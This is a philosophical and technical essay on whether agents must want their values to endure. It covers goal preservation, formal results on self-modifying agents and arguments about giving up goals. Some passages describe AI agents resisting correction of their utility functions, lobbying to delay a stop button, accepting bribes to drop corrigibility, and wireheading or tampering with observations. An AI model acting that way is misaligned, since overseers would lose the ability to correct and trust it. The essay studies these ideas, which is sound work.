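# Do Agents Necessarily Want Their Values to Endure? Value Persistence and Competition Among Value Systems

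## Three claims about values that last

Value persistence means that an agent continues to hold a value and act on it over time. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* gives marriage vows and company mission statements as examples of how people already work for it. Philosophers, evolutionary theorists and artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether every agent must want its values to persist, whether persistence matters morally, and whether competition favours those who pursue it. These are different questions, though they are easy to confuse, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

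In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced artificial intelligences would protect their goals from modification. His example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. It then stops collecting and preserving books and starts destroying them. Omohundro (2009) repeats the example in *AGI-08 Talk* and allows that a chance mutation could cause the same change. The outcome is so bad by the agent's original values that Omohundro expects such systems to "go to great lengths to protect their utility functions". A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and Omohundro uses it to represent the agent's values.

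Suppose the agent sees the arsonist coming. It will survive being altered, since the same machine will still be running afterwards, with the same memories and skills. But it will no longer love books, book lovers will have one fewer ally and one more enemy, and books will burn. These losses occur together, so we can't tell from the story alone which of them the agent has reason to prevent. Small changes to the story separate them. If the arsonist altered the agent and then shut it in an empty room forever, the agent would lose its love of books but could not harm them. If he left the agent alone and set fire to the library himself, the agent would still love books, but the ones in the library would be destroyed.

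### Agents, values and value systems

An agent is a system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Omohundro described intelligent systems this way in his talk, and added that it makes no difference whether engineers build them from neural nets or theorem provers. People are agents in this sense, and firms and governments may be too, at least when their members work toward the same goal.

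A value, or final value, is something an agent cares about for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, similarly say that an object has final value if it is valuable "as an end". But they are discussing what is worth valuing, while this report uses "value" for what an agent does care about, even though the agent may be wrong to care about it. An agent can also value the same thing both for its own sake and as a means, as the philosopher Tenen points out. A collector may love a first edition and also count on the money it would sell for.

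An agent's values change when its ends change, but not when only its means do. An agent is instrumentally rational insofar as it takes suitable means to its ends, whatever those ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits his desires, whatever he ought to desire. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) limits his argument about keeping one's goals to final goals, since any intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as it learns more. A librarian who moves texts from paper to microfilm to help them survive has changed her means but still has the same end.

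A value system is a set of values that many agents can hold and pass on to one another, such as the teaching of a religion or the code of a profession. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) instead uses the term for a single machine's current motivations. Unlike a single agent's motivations, a shared value system can outlast all its present holders by continuing in their pupils.

### Four things that can last

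Someone who hopes their values will survive may care about what happens to the person who holds them, whether people still hold them, how much influence those people have, or whether the values are realised.

The person lasts if the same agent continues to exist, whatever its values. The holding of a value lasts if someone continues to care about it, even if that is someone else; this is value persistence in the strict sense. Influence is the power that a value's holders have over what happens, through their numbers, their money or the agents who work for them. It can extend well beyond the holder's body. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects machines to protect themselves against damage by copying themselves or by creating proxy agents to promote their goals. A value is realised to the extent that the world is the way its holders want or wanted it to be, whether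 or not anyone still holds it.

Suppose a library keeps every book ever printed safe for ever, but nobody loves books any more. The last people who did are alive and content, and have taken up gardening. If they once wanted only that books exist and come to no harm, their old value is as fully realised as it could be, even though nobody still holds it. Whether their influence has lasted depends on how the library keeps going. For example, if an endowment they left when they still loved books pays for the roof, they still have influence through it.

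There could be a world where everyone loves books but no books exist, because a blight has eaten all the paper and nobody can find a material that resists it. Parents still teach their children to love books, and book lovers sit in every government. Everyone would hold the value, and its holders would have as much influence as possible. The value could persist without ever being realised, whether the same individuals lived on or each generation died and passed the love on to the next.

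How fully a value can be realised without being held depends on the value. Someone who wants people to read books with love gets little from the silent library, because other people's love of books is part of what that person wants. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by certain values, such as compassion. That agent cannot get what it wants unless those values motivate it. Most goals do not involve anyone's motives in this way. One example is counting the grains of sand on a beach, which Bostrom gives as something an artificial mind might care about.

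The same choice came up in the discussion of *Value Deathism*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares calm acceptance of changing values with calm acceptance of death. One commenter asked whether it is more important that people of the future share one's values or that those values are fulfilled. *Value Deathism* is mainly concerned with fulfilment. It argues that future agents with different values will not shape the future to suit present ones, so the future will be much less good than it could have been. On that view, it is a disaster if people stop holding a value because the value will then be less well fulfilled. Someone could also mind the loss of the value for its own sake, and would then have something to regret even if it were completely fulfilled.

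### The claims and their independence

The *necessity claim* is that any agent, simply by being an agent with values, must want those values to persist. The *priority claim* is that what matters morally is that values persist, not that the individuals who hold them do. The *selection claim* is that, over time, value systems that lead their holders to keep them and pass them on displace those that do not.

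None of these claims entails another. Suppose members of one religion raise their children strictly in the faith and pursue those who stray, while members of another pray with equal devotion but don't think about who will pray after them. If the stricter religion crowded out the other over a thousand years, and the same thing happened wherever two such systems met, the selection claim would be true. The necessity claim would still be false, because the easygoing believers had values without wanting them to last. If anything, the selection claim requires people like them. If every agent had to want its values to last, value systems could differ only in how hard or how well their holders worked at it, and there would be no system without that aim for the others to displace.

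The inference also fails in the other direction, since everyone might want their values to last while luck decided whose did. Tomasik, writing about which values will control the future, points to good and bad investments and to wars that destroy one country's wealth and spare another's. Such events could outweigh any advantage gained by trying to preserve one's values.

It also doesn't follow from what agents want that morality supports it. Every agent could want its values to last even if morality is about persons. Suppose the madman with the button also wants his longing for war to survive him. That gives nobody else a moral reason to keep the longing alive. Conversely, the persistence of compassion might matter more than anything else in a world whose kind inhabitants had never wondered whether compassion would outlast them.

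Success in competition is no better a guide to what matters most, since a cruel creed can outlive a gentle one without being better. Principia Cybernetica's *Ethics*, a page from a website on evolutionary philosophy, uses the name "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that natural evolution determines human goals, or that we can deduce them from it. To get from the selection claim to the priority claim, we need an extra premise that whatever lasts is good because it lasts. To get there from the necessity claim, we need a similar premise about whatever all agents want. Such premises may have defenders, but they are moral claims, and we can't get them from studying agents or history.

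### How strong is "must"?

The necessity claim is really a family of claims, because "must" can mean several things.

The claim that agents want their values to endure can mean that they *always* do. On this reading, no possible agent with values is indifferent to whether those values persist, so one coherent counterexample would refute the claim.

The claim that agents want their values to endure can mean that they usually do, other things equal. On this reading, most agents, with most values and in most situations, have some reason to keep their values, though other reasons may outweigh it. A single counterexample would not refute this version. A critic would have to show that the exceptions are common, or that the reason is too weak to make much difference to what agents do.

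The claim can also hold *as a matter of definition*, so that an attitude its owner would be content to lose does not count as valuing. Any counterexample is then relabelled. The easygoing believers, for instance, had only a habit of prayer or a taste for it, and no experiment could show otherwise. The dispute becomes whether the definition fits what people ordinarily mean by valuing something. An engineer who has built a machine with goals also cannot use the definition to predict whether the machine will guard them, since the machine may have goals without having values in the defined sense.

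Writers on machine intelligence have put forward the "usually" version because an agent that keeps its goal is more likely to go on serving it. The title of Omohundro's 2013 piece refers to universal drives, but he defines a drive as a tendency that a system will act upon "unless something explicitly contradicts" it, and he describes a few "rare and artificial" situations in which a system would want to change its utility function. Bostrom calls the tendency to preserve goals goal-content integrity. He claims it for a wide range of final goals and situations, and he lists circumstances in which an agent may alter its goals on purpose, for instance so that others can trust its promises. Armstrong likewise writes that preserving the value system is an instrumental goal for "most value systems". A counterexample to "always" therefore does not refute their claims.

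The definitional version of the claim comes from the philosophy of caring. According to a review of his book *The Reasons of Love*, Harry Frankfurt distinguishes desiring something from caring about it. He may want an ice cream cone for the pleasure of eating it without caring about eating it. For Frankfurt, a person who cares about something typically also wants their desire for it to last, so wanting the desire to persist is part, or nearly part, of what "caring" means. A commenter on *Value Deathism* argued similarly, though more roughly, that anyone at ease with a world optimised for values other than their own is probably not thinking about terminal (final) values.

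The nearest source for the other two claims is evolutionary ethics, which tries to base an account of what is good on natural selection. Principia Cybernetica's *Evolutionary Values*, by Francis Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn and Valentin Turchin, takes survival "in the most general sense" as the primary value. It then widens survival to fitness, the probability that "our genes (or memes)" will still be around in future generations, where memes are cultural codes of conduct. This is close to the priority claim, since what has to last is something that passes from one individual to the next. It differs slightly because genes count alongside codes of conduct, and because the ultimate good is the continuation of evolution itself.

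A form of the selection claim appears on the same page. The authors argue that organisms whose genes did not promote fitness have disappeared, and they want selection among codes of conduct to take over where genetic selection has left people selfish. However, they do not claim to deduce their ethics from these facts. Principia Cybernetica's *Will for immortality* finds a will to immortality common to the world's ethical and religious teachings, but adds that nobody can justify it as the ultimate goal for people, because ultimate goals are a matter of free choice.

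## Why keeping one's goals usually serves them

An agent that cares about books has a practical reason to go on caring about them, because if it stops, it will probably do less for books. Omohundro and Bostrom both base their case for goal preservation (acting to keep one's present final goals from changing) on this reasoning. The reason is instrumental, so it applies even if the agent feels no attachment to its goals or pride in them.

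Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about machine intelligence, gives the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die and can see that the pill would lead him to kill. If he took it, he might be delighted afterwards, but that is no reason for him to take it now.

### What the argument needs

The argument applies only to agents that care about what happens later. An agent that wants only to ring a bell this minute gains nothing by keeping that goal once the minute is over. But if it wants the bell to ring every morning for a year, it is more likely to succeed if it still has that goal months later.

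The argument also requires that the agent's later self act on the goals it has then, and make some difference by doing so. If the pill began to work only after Gandhi's death, it would never lead him to kill anyone, and the argument would give him no reason to refuse it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* supplies part of this premise by claiming that an advanced AI will probably be "the best entity to achieve its goals". That is more plausible for an agent working alone than for one of many. Omohundro expects that if a system copies itself, each copy will still protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to its utility function than of the other copies'. But he adds that losing any one copy matters less when there are many. It should also matter less if one copy merely loses interest in the goal, though a copy that starts working against it could still do a lot of harm.

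Finally, the agent has to judge the change by the goals it has now. We can describe an agent that judges its options in another way, and such an agent may take the pill. The premise can still seem too obvious to mention, because Gandhi has only his present goals to decide with.

If all this holds, a change to an agent's final goals will usually make its present ones less likely to be achieved, so the agent has some reason to prevent the change. Bostrom's exceptions still apply, and there is also the question of whether an agent that has already given up a goal is irrational if it then acts against that goal.

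The argument leaves open how much the agent should give up to keep its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow warns against inferring that something is rational to pursue from the fact that it would be useful to have. He thinks a billion dollars might help him with his ends, but he isn't at all likely to pursue it, since he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get. Similarly, an agent might be better off with its goals intact and still spend no time guarding them, if it could do more for books by spending that time saving them.

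### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument and looked for agents to which it doesn't apply. At each time step in their model, the agent acts and then receives an observation. It also picks its utility function for the next step, which can be the one it already has. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action given everything that has happened so far, so changing the utility function also changes the policy. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, for every step of delay.

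The agent chooses whatever scores highest on its value function, which adds up the utility it expects from an action and everything after it. Write t for the present step and uₜ for the present utility function. For any step k from the present one onwards, uₖ₊₁ is the utility function that the agent will have just after that step, and hₖ is everything that has happened in the world up to then. E stands for an expected value, and each sum runs over all steps from t onwards. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions:

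- The *hedonistic* value function is Eⁱᵍ[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)]. It scores each step by the utility function that the agent will have by then. A hedonistic agent therefore wants its future selves to be satisfied, whatever it is that satisfies them.
- The *ignorant* value function is Eⁱᵍ[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)]. It scores every step by the present utility function. But Eⁱᵍ assumes that the agent's present policy will go on choosing its actions, however the agent changes itself.
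- The *realistic* value function is Eʳᵉ[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)]. It also scores every step by the present utility function, and Eʳᵉ allows for the fact that a changed agent will follow its changed policy.

As written, the hedonistic function, like the ignorant one, does not account for changes in the agent's future behaviour. However, Everitt and colleagues note that their result about hedonistic agents also holds for a version that does.

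Suppose an agent saves 10 books a day for three days. After the first day, it can change itself so that it will burn 20 books on each of the remaining two days and enjoy it. Under its present values, a saved book counts as 1 and a burnt book as −1, but under its new values a burnt book would count as 1.

A realistic agent compares 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 with 10 − 20 − 20 = −30, and refuses. A hedonistic agent that foresees the fires compares 30 with 10 + 20 + 20 = 50, because it will love the fires by the time it lights them, and accepts. An ignorant agent expects to go on saving books either way, so it compares 30 with 30 and is indifferent. These numbers lie outside the model's allowed range, but shifting and shrinking them to fit would not change the order, and neither would discounting the later days.

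### What the theorems prove

The theorem about hedonistic agents concerns a utility function that gives the highest score, 1, to everything that could happen. Switching to this function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because it then expects 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total. If the agent in the example could choose any utility function, it would therefore not need to do anything about the fires. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing program that finds a bug in its text interface and types in a command permanently setting its own utility to 1. The program then has the highest possible utility and no longer cares whether it wins at chess. They say that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its score.

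The theorem states that the ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies if they differ only in how it modifies itself at some step. It therefore has no basis for choosing between leaving itself alone and damaging its own circuits, and may do either.

The theorem about realistic agents says that self-modification does no harm by the agent's original utility function, u₁. Suppose that the agent's first policy, π₁, is the best one by the realistic value function, and that by step t it has replaced this policy with πₜ. Then for any history h that its own choices have led to,

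Q₁ʳᵉ(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁ʳᵉ(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ʳᵉ is the realistic value of an action as judged by u₁. In other words, what the agent does now is worth as much by its original values as what it would have done had it never changed.

The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that, after some possible observation, would do something worse under u₁ than its original policy would. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so adopting the new policy would lower its expected total. An agent that always chooses the best option therefore won't adopt it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

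Hibbard had shown only that at least one best policy leaves itself unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that every best policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, if any, even when the agent breaks ties at random. The agent may rewrite itself to compute faster, for instance, as long as it still acts equally well.

They call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because u₁, which these agents maximise, is also the measure of performance. This limits how much the theorem can support the claim that agents necessarily want their values to persist. Having a utility function isn't enough to make an agent preserve its goals. The agent must also foresee what it will do after a change and judge this by its present goals. The hedonistic agent has a utility function and gives it up at the first opportunity, so it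 looks like a counterexample to the claim. A defender could reply that this agent has only one real value, a high score, and keeps it throughout. But then its utility function never described what it valued, and we would need some other way to tell what an agent values before we could test the claim.

The theorems also depend on several assumptions about the agent and its situation:

- The agent can make any modification at any time, and it knows what each one would do. Everitt and colleagues overstate its powers on purpose, since an agent that leaves such powers unused will also leave weaker ones unused.
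- It never makes a mistake in choosing the best option.
- Its utility functions neither reward nor punish modification as such, and what it expects to observe doesn't depend on how it has modified itself.
- Nobody else can change the agent's utility function.

The result doesn't rule out an agent tampering with what it observes. A realistic chess program wouldn't set its own utility to 1, but it might still alter the chessboard program to make it report wins.

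A realistic agent isn't always desirable, either. If its designers made a mistake in u₁, the agent will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they meant it to learn better values by revising u₁ over time, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption that the agent always chooses perfectly. They considered an agent whose initial choices are worth at most a small amount ε less than the best available, with later utility discounted. Such an agent does not necessarily stay close to its original goals.

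This is because a loss of size δ at step t is discounted to γᵗ⁻¹δ at the first step. The agent can therefore turn itself into something that loses as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ by step t and still be within ε of the best at the start. The loss cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), the total amount there is to lose. For example, if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the agent can lose at most 10. The expected loss can be about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44 steps, and the whole 10 after 66 steps.

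Tětek and colleagues show that this worst case can almost happen, but they don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate so badly. By the agent's initial standards, the loss is small, because the agent hardly cares about the distant steps where most of it occurs. The instrumental argument applies only to agents that care about the future, so an agent that cares less about each day than the one before has less reason to keep its goals for the long run.

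Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that always choose the option they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too strong a preference for the near future. These faults do less damage. The agents lose something compared with an agent without such faults, but being able to modify themselves doesn't make the loss grow over time, because they preserve their slightly wrong goals as faithfully as they would have preserved the right ones.

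Knowing that it makes mistakes might help an agent by making it more reluctant to change its goals. However, Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about its mistakes would be open to the same mistakes.

### What the agent protects and at what price

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a realistic agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 for each one after that. An electric car is always worth 1. By default, people press the button at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can make nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. If it has any lobbying power, it lobbies to delay the press.

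Holtman wanted an agent that wouldn't resist correction, so he added a term to its reward function that compensates it for the reward it loses when someone presses its stop button. The agent then stops trying to influence whether people press the button. It still has reason to protect its reward function, including the new term, and Holtman tested how far it would go to do so.

At the third step he let the agent change the reward it would get for electric cars before the press, without losing any production. It was indifferent to setting this reward at 0.5 or 1.5, but it refused to set it at 2 or more, because petrol cars are worth 2. As long as electric cars are worth less than that, the agent will make petrol cars before the press. At 2 it might start making electric cars, which are worth less by its present reward function.

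The instrumental argument gives an agent reason to protect its values only where a change would affect what it does. Suppose a book lover also has views about how to look after clay tablets but will never come across one. The argument gives her no reason to keep those views. It therefore doesn't establish the necessity claim, which covers everything an agent values.

Holtman also introduced a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it gives up the term that makes it accept correction. The agent turned down offers of up to 4 cars and accepted 6. After accepting, it went back to lobbying for delay. To make the agent harder to bribe, Holtman tried a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. The agent then refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

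The penalty makes the agent want to keep its reward function for its own sake, not just for what the function will bring about. Holtman warns that if the penalty is too large, the agent would divert a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites. Someone could also extort two cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat wasn't very credible.

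In a simpler version of Holtman's model, where the reward function lies outside the world and nothing can alter it, the agent devotes no resources to protecting its values because they are already safe. Holtman defines his agents as all-knowing maximisers, so the simulations show what the argument implies in particular cases, but they aren't evidence of how any existing machine behaves.

### Do most desires favour keeping them?

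Writers on this subject tend to discuss goals such as saving books or making paperclips, which an agent has clear reasons to keep. These examples may not be representative of goals in general. Gallow tests this by imagining an agent called Sia whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires.

He assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how much Sia desires it. We expect the same number for each outcome, and the actual number is as likely to be higher by any given amount as lower by that amount. Knowing some of the numbers doesn't help us predict the others. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, her desires are therefore as likely to favour one as the other, even if one of the acts is keeping her desires.

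The result changes if she has another choice afterwards. Suppose Sia first decides whether to keep her desires, and then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires, she will certainly choose *a*. When she cares only about the prize, keeping her desires can't hurt her. If she prefers *a*, she gets it either way, and if she prefers *b*, she gets it only by keeping her desires.

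Sia may also care whether her desires change. If so, she compares getting *a* with changed desires against the better of getting *a* or *b* with her current desires. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so Sia has a two-thirds chance of keeping her desires. Gallow claims only that the chance is above a half.

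He thinks that the same mechanism should work in many other decisions, but he doesn't prove that it works in all or most of them. That would require a way to say how likely Sia is to face each kind of decision, and he knows of no natural way to do so. He also gives a case in which keeping a desire prevents her from satisfying it. Sia wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pushing it will make her want only to push the right one, and pushing that will make her want to push the left one again. If she insists on keeping her present desire, she can never push the left button.

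Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would pursue. He finds a weak bias towards it, and no similar bias towards survival, acquiring resources or improving one's own mind. An agent with this bias is more likely than not to keep its desires in a simple choice, but it is far from certain to defend them, and other considerations might outweigh the bias in a complicated choice. Gallow also grants only for the sake of argument that we should treat an artificial agent's desires as random. He suggests that if we train a machine for some task, we may have more reason to expect it to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other desires it could have had.

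### What it means to promote a goal

Saying that keeping a goal serves it means that keeping it promotes the goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments like Bostrom's are incomplete until we know what promoting a goal is. He challenges the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, but we can ask the same question about preserving goals.

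The natural view is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the agent more likely to achieve it than some baseline would. Sharadin argues that the baseline can't be doing nothing, using the case of a job applicant who will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything else. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make his success more likely than doing nothing does. The objection matters here because an agent can often keep its goals by doing nothing. If doing nothing is the baseline, then Gandhi doesn't promote peace by leaving the pill on the table.

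Sharadin considers other baselines, finds similar problems with them, and concludes that if we explain promotion in terms of probability, we should always compare one act with another. The applicant promotes his goal by doing nothing *rather than* by writing a letter. This weakens the argument about resources. Almost any agent has reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources rather than none, but few agents will face only those two options. And many goals give no reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than moderate ones. If Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars won't make him any more likely to succeed than one dollar will.

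The case that preserving a goal promotes it is stronger than the case that acquiring resources does, because when someone offers an agent a pill or an alteration, we know which options to compare. An agent that loves books will clearly save more of them by keeping that love than by becoming a book burner. But we can't conclude that keeping a goal promotes it whatever the alternative. If the agent came to love everything written, whether in books or on scrolls, it might save just as many books as before. And if it could spend an afternoon rescuing books from a burning library instead of guarding its goal, guarding the goal may well be the worse choice.

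Sharadin also considers a different account, on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. He argues that having more resources doesn't by itself make the world more like one in which somebody has counted all the grains of sand. Similarly, an agent's still loving books tomorrow doesn't by itself save any books. However, the argument seems to depend on how much of the world we compare. Over all three days of the earlier example, the history with 30 saved books fits the agent's goal far better than the one with 10 saved and 40 burnt, and the difference is due to the agent's refusing the alteration.

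The need to keep a goal is clearest when the goal is open-ended, such as Bostrom's example of calculating the digits of pi. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. An agent's reason to preserve a goal depends mainly on how long the goal takes to achieve. An agent that wants only to buy a stick of gum right now will have no use for that goal tomorrow.

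## Whether giving up a goal is ever irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that it is not instrumentally irrational for an agent to give up a goal. They accept that an agent is normally more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it, and that keeping it can therefore be rational. They claim that an intelligent machine could change its goals without reasoning badly, but they do not predict that such machines will.

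Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. The timing problem is that it is hard to say when she went wrong, since there was no cake to eat on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday. An agent that changes its goal, they write, "does not thereby fail to take a required means" for achieving a goal it has. It can do everything the goal requires until it gives the goal up, and after that it is no longer required to pursue it.

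### Rationality about means and about ends

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, their term for instrumental rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Someone who wants to count the grains of sand on a beach is means-rational when she buys a good sieve. If she then decides that the count isn't worth doing and gives it up, she is ends-rational.

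An ends-rational agent might well give up a goal if it found good reasons to. But people who expect machines to preserve their goals can't easily assume that the machines will be ends-rational, because they usually also accept what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If great intelligence made an agent choose its ends well, a brilliant machine might see that counting sand is pointless and stop. So the argument that machines will preserve their goals has to rest on means-rationality alone.

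This restriction also limits what we can learn from Gandhi and the pill. Gandhi thinks killing is wrong, so he may have a moral reason not to turn himself into a killer. A person may also be worse off after losing a goal. Suppose the last human on Earth wants to have consistent values, gives up that goal and is less happy as a result. Southan would say this person has made a mistake about their own well-being, but not an instrumental one. A machine might have no moral beliefs and no well-being, so neither reason would apply to it.

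To test the instrumental argument, we therefore need an example where morality and well-being make little difference, such as painting a wall. But first we need to know what instrumental rationality requires.

### Narrow and wide scope

Suppose Nora intends to visit an island tonight and believes that she must leave for the ferry at eight. At eight she is sitting in an armchair with no intention of getting up. On the *narrow-scope* reading of the instrumental requirement, because she has this end and this belief, rationality requires her to intend to leave. On the *wide-scope* reading, rationality requires only that she not have this end and this belief while lacking the intention to leave.

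Now suppose she stays in the chair and gives up the trip. On the wide-scope reading, she has done what rationality required, since she no longer has the forbidden combination of attitudes. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality required her to intend to leave for as long as she intended to visit the island. She never intended to leave, so she didn't meet that requirement, though it stopped applying to her when she gave up the trip.

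The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways for someone in Nora's position to comply with the wide-scope requirement. She can intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary, for example by persuading herself that there is a later ferry. One objection is that the wide-scope reading treats these as equally good, though giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two. A defender could answer that the requirement only forbids a combination of attitudes, and that we need other principles to decide which to change. But then showing that dropping an end restores coherence doesn't show that dropping it was sensible.

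The wide-scope reading suits Southan and colleagues better, because it allows an agent to comply by dropping its goal. But even the narrow-scope requirement stops applying once the agent no longer has the goal. On both readings, then, an agent can violate the requirement only while it has the goal, so critics of the timing problem have to find a mistake the agent makes during that time.

### Marian and the blue wall

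Critics think a simplified version of a case from the paper shows that giving up a goal can be irrational. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day, she leaves the wall half blue and goes for a walk.

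If the timing argument is right, she is never irrational. On the first day she wanted a blue wall and was painting it. On the second day she did nothing to make the wall blue, but she no longer wanted it to be blue.

The critics reply that she was irrational on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue, and she knew it wouldn't be unless she kept wanting it. Keeping the goal was therefore a necessary means to achieving it, like having enough paint, and she chose not to take that means.

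Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that Marian would normally be irrational if she deprived herself today of the means she needs tomorrow, for instance by pouring her paint down the drain. But they make an exception when she will lack the goal itself. By the time she fails to paint the wall, painting it will no longer be her goal, so she will never fail to achieve a goal she has at the time.

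This answer doesn't work, because it is irrational to fail to take the means to a goal, but not to fail to achieve it. If Marian presses the button, paints for two days and then has her work ruined by a rainstorm, she hasn't been irrational. If she does nothing and a neighbour happens to paint the wall blue, she was still irrational to rely on luck, even though her goal was achieved. Her rationality depends on what she chose and what she knew at the time, not on whether she still has the goal when the results come in.

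The reason Southan and colleagues give for the exception would also excuse too much. Suppose a mother wants her children to inherit her house and knows that they won't unless she signs a will. She keeps putting it off and dies without signing. By the time the house goes to someone else, she no longer has any goals, so she too never fails at a goal while she has it. Yet not signing was surely irrational. Southan and colleagues could say that their exception doesn't cover her, since a will isn't a goal, but they would then need some other reason to treat goals differently from wills.

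They have a better case if Marian gives up the goal at the same moment she decides not to press the button. The wide-scope requirement forbids her to want a blue wall, believe that she must press the button to get one, and not intend to press it, all at the same time. She is never in that state, so changing her mind in this way doesn't violate the requirement.

However, the agents in these stories don't usually lose their goals this way. Gandhi would have to swallow the pill while he still wanted nobody to die, and Marian leaves the button alone while she still wants the wall to be blue. Even Ronya still has her goal on Monday night, when she deliberates about whether to keep it. An agent that decides to drop a goal can first weigh the decision against that goal, and it may have another goal that matters more. For example, Marian might want a free evening more than a blue wall, and reaching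 the button might take all evening. The critics can allow that she would then be rational to let the goal go.

Southan and colleagues' conclusion also doesn't follow from their argument. They deny that a rational agent "will tend to preserve its goals" in order to be better at achieving them. But an agent can tend to do something it isn't required to do. If keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and an agent usually does what makes success more likely, it will usually keep its goals, even if dropping them would be permissible. Gallow argues for a bias of this kind in *Instrumental Convergence?*, and the timing problem doesn't count against it.

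### The goal and her goal

Southan and colleagues also discuss what they call the goal-first objection, which starts from the goal rather than from whoever has it. If the goal is a blue wall, then a wall that stays half blue fails to meet it, whatever Marian wants by then. Southan answers that someone who drops a goal may fail by that goal's standard, but she never fails by her own goal, because the dropped goal is no longer hers.

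This is a good answer for the second day. A goal places no demands on people who don't have it, even if they once did. A woman who wanted to be an astronaut when she was six isn't irrational if she never applies to be one.

On the first day, though, Marian still has the goal, and she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she will still want that tomorrow. Other goals are conditional. Ronya probably wants to eat cake only for as long as she enjoys it, which may be why losing that goal seems harmless. If Marian wanted to paint only as a hobby, she could also stop without regret. But the timing problem is supposed to apply to every goal, including unconditional ones.

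### Which goal should judge the future?

Critics of the timing problem often say that an agent should judge the future by its current goal, not by the goal it will have later. Everitt and colleagues draw roughly this distinction between realistic and hedonistic agents.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that rain will ruin Marian's paint even if she presses the button. If she loses her goal, her only goal on the second day will be to go for a walk, which she can do in any weather. For simplicity, we score only the end of the second day, giving 1 if she has achieved the goal and 0 if she hasn't. Judged by her present goal, pressing the button has an expected score of 0.9 and not pressing it has an expected score of 0. Judged by the goal she will have on the second day, pressing has an expected score of 0.9 and not pressing has an expected score of 1.

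A hedonistic Marian would therefore not press the button, but Southan isn't defending that way of choosing. Southan claims only that dropping a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, not that it satisfies anything. Southan suggests that an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens.

Such an agent's choice depends on whether it also counts successes. If Marian counts only failures, pressing the button brings a 0.1 chance of failure and not pressing brings none, so she should prefer to lose the goal. The same would be true of any goal at which she might fail. If instead she counts a success as 1 and a failure as −1, and ignores whatever happens once the goal is gone, pressing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and not pressing is worth 0, so she should press.

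Neither way of counting makes Marian indifferent between keeping the goal and dropping it. To say that she may do either, Southan has to use a pass-or-fail test rather than a score that she tries to raise. She passes as long as she never fails at a goal she still has. But an agent could pass every time by giving up each goal as soon as it became difficult, and we wouldn't usually think of such an agent as good at choosing means to its ends.

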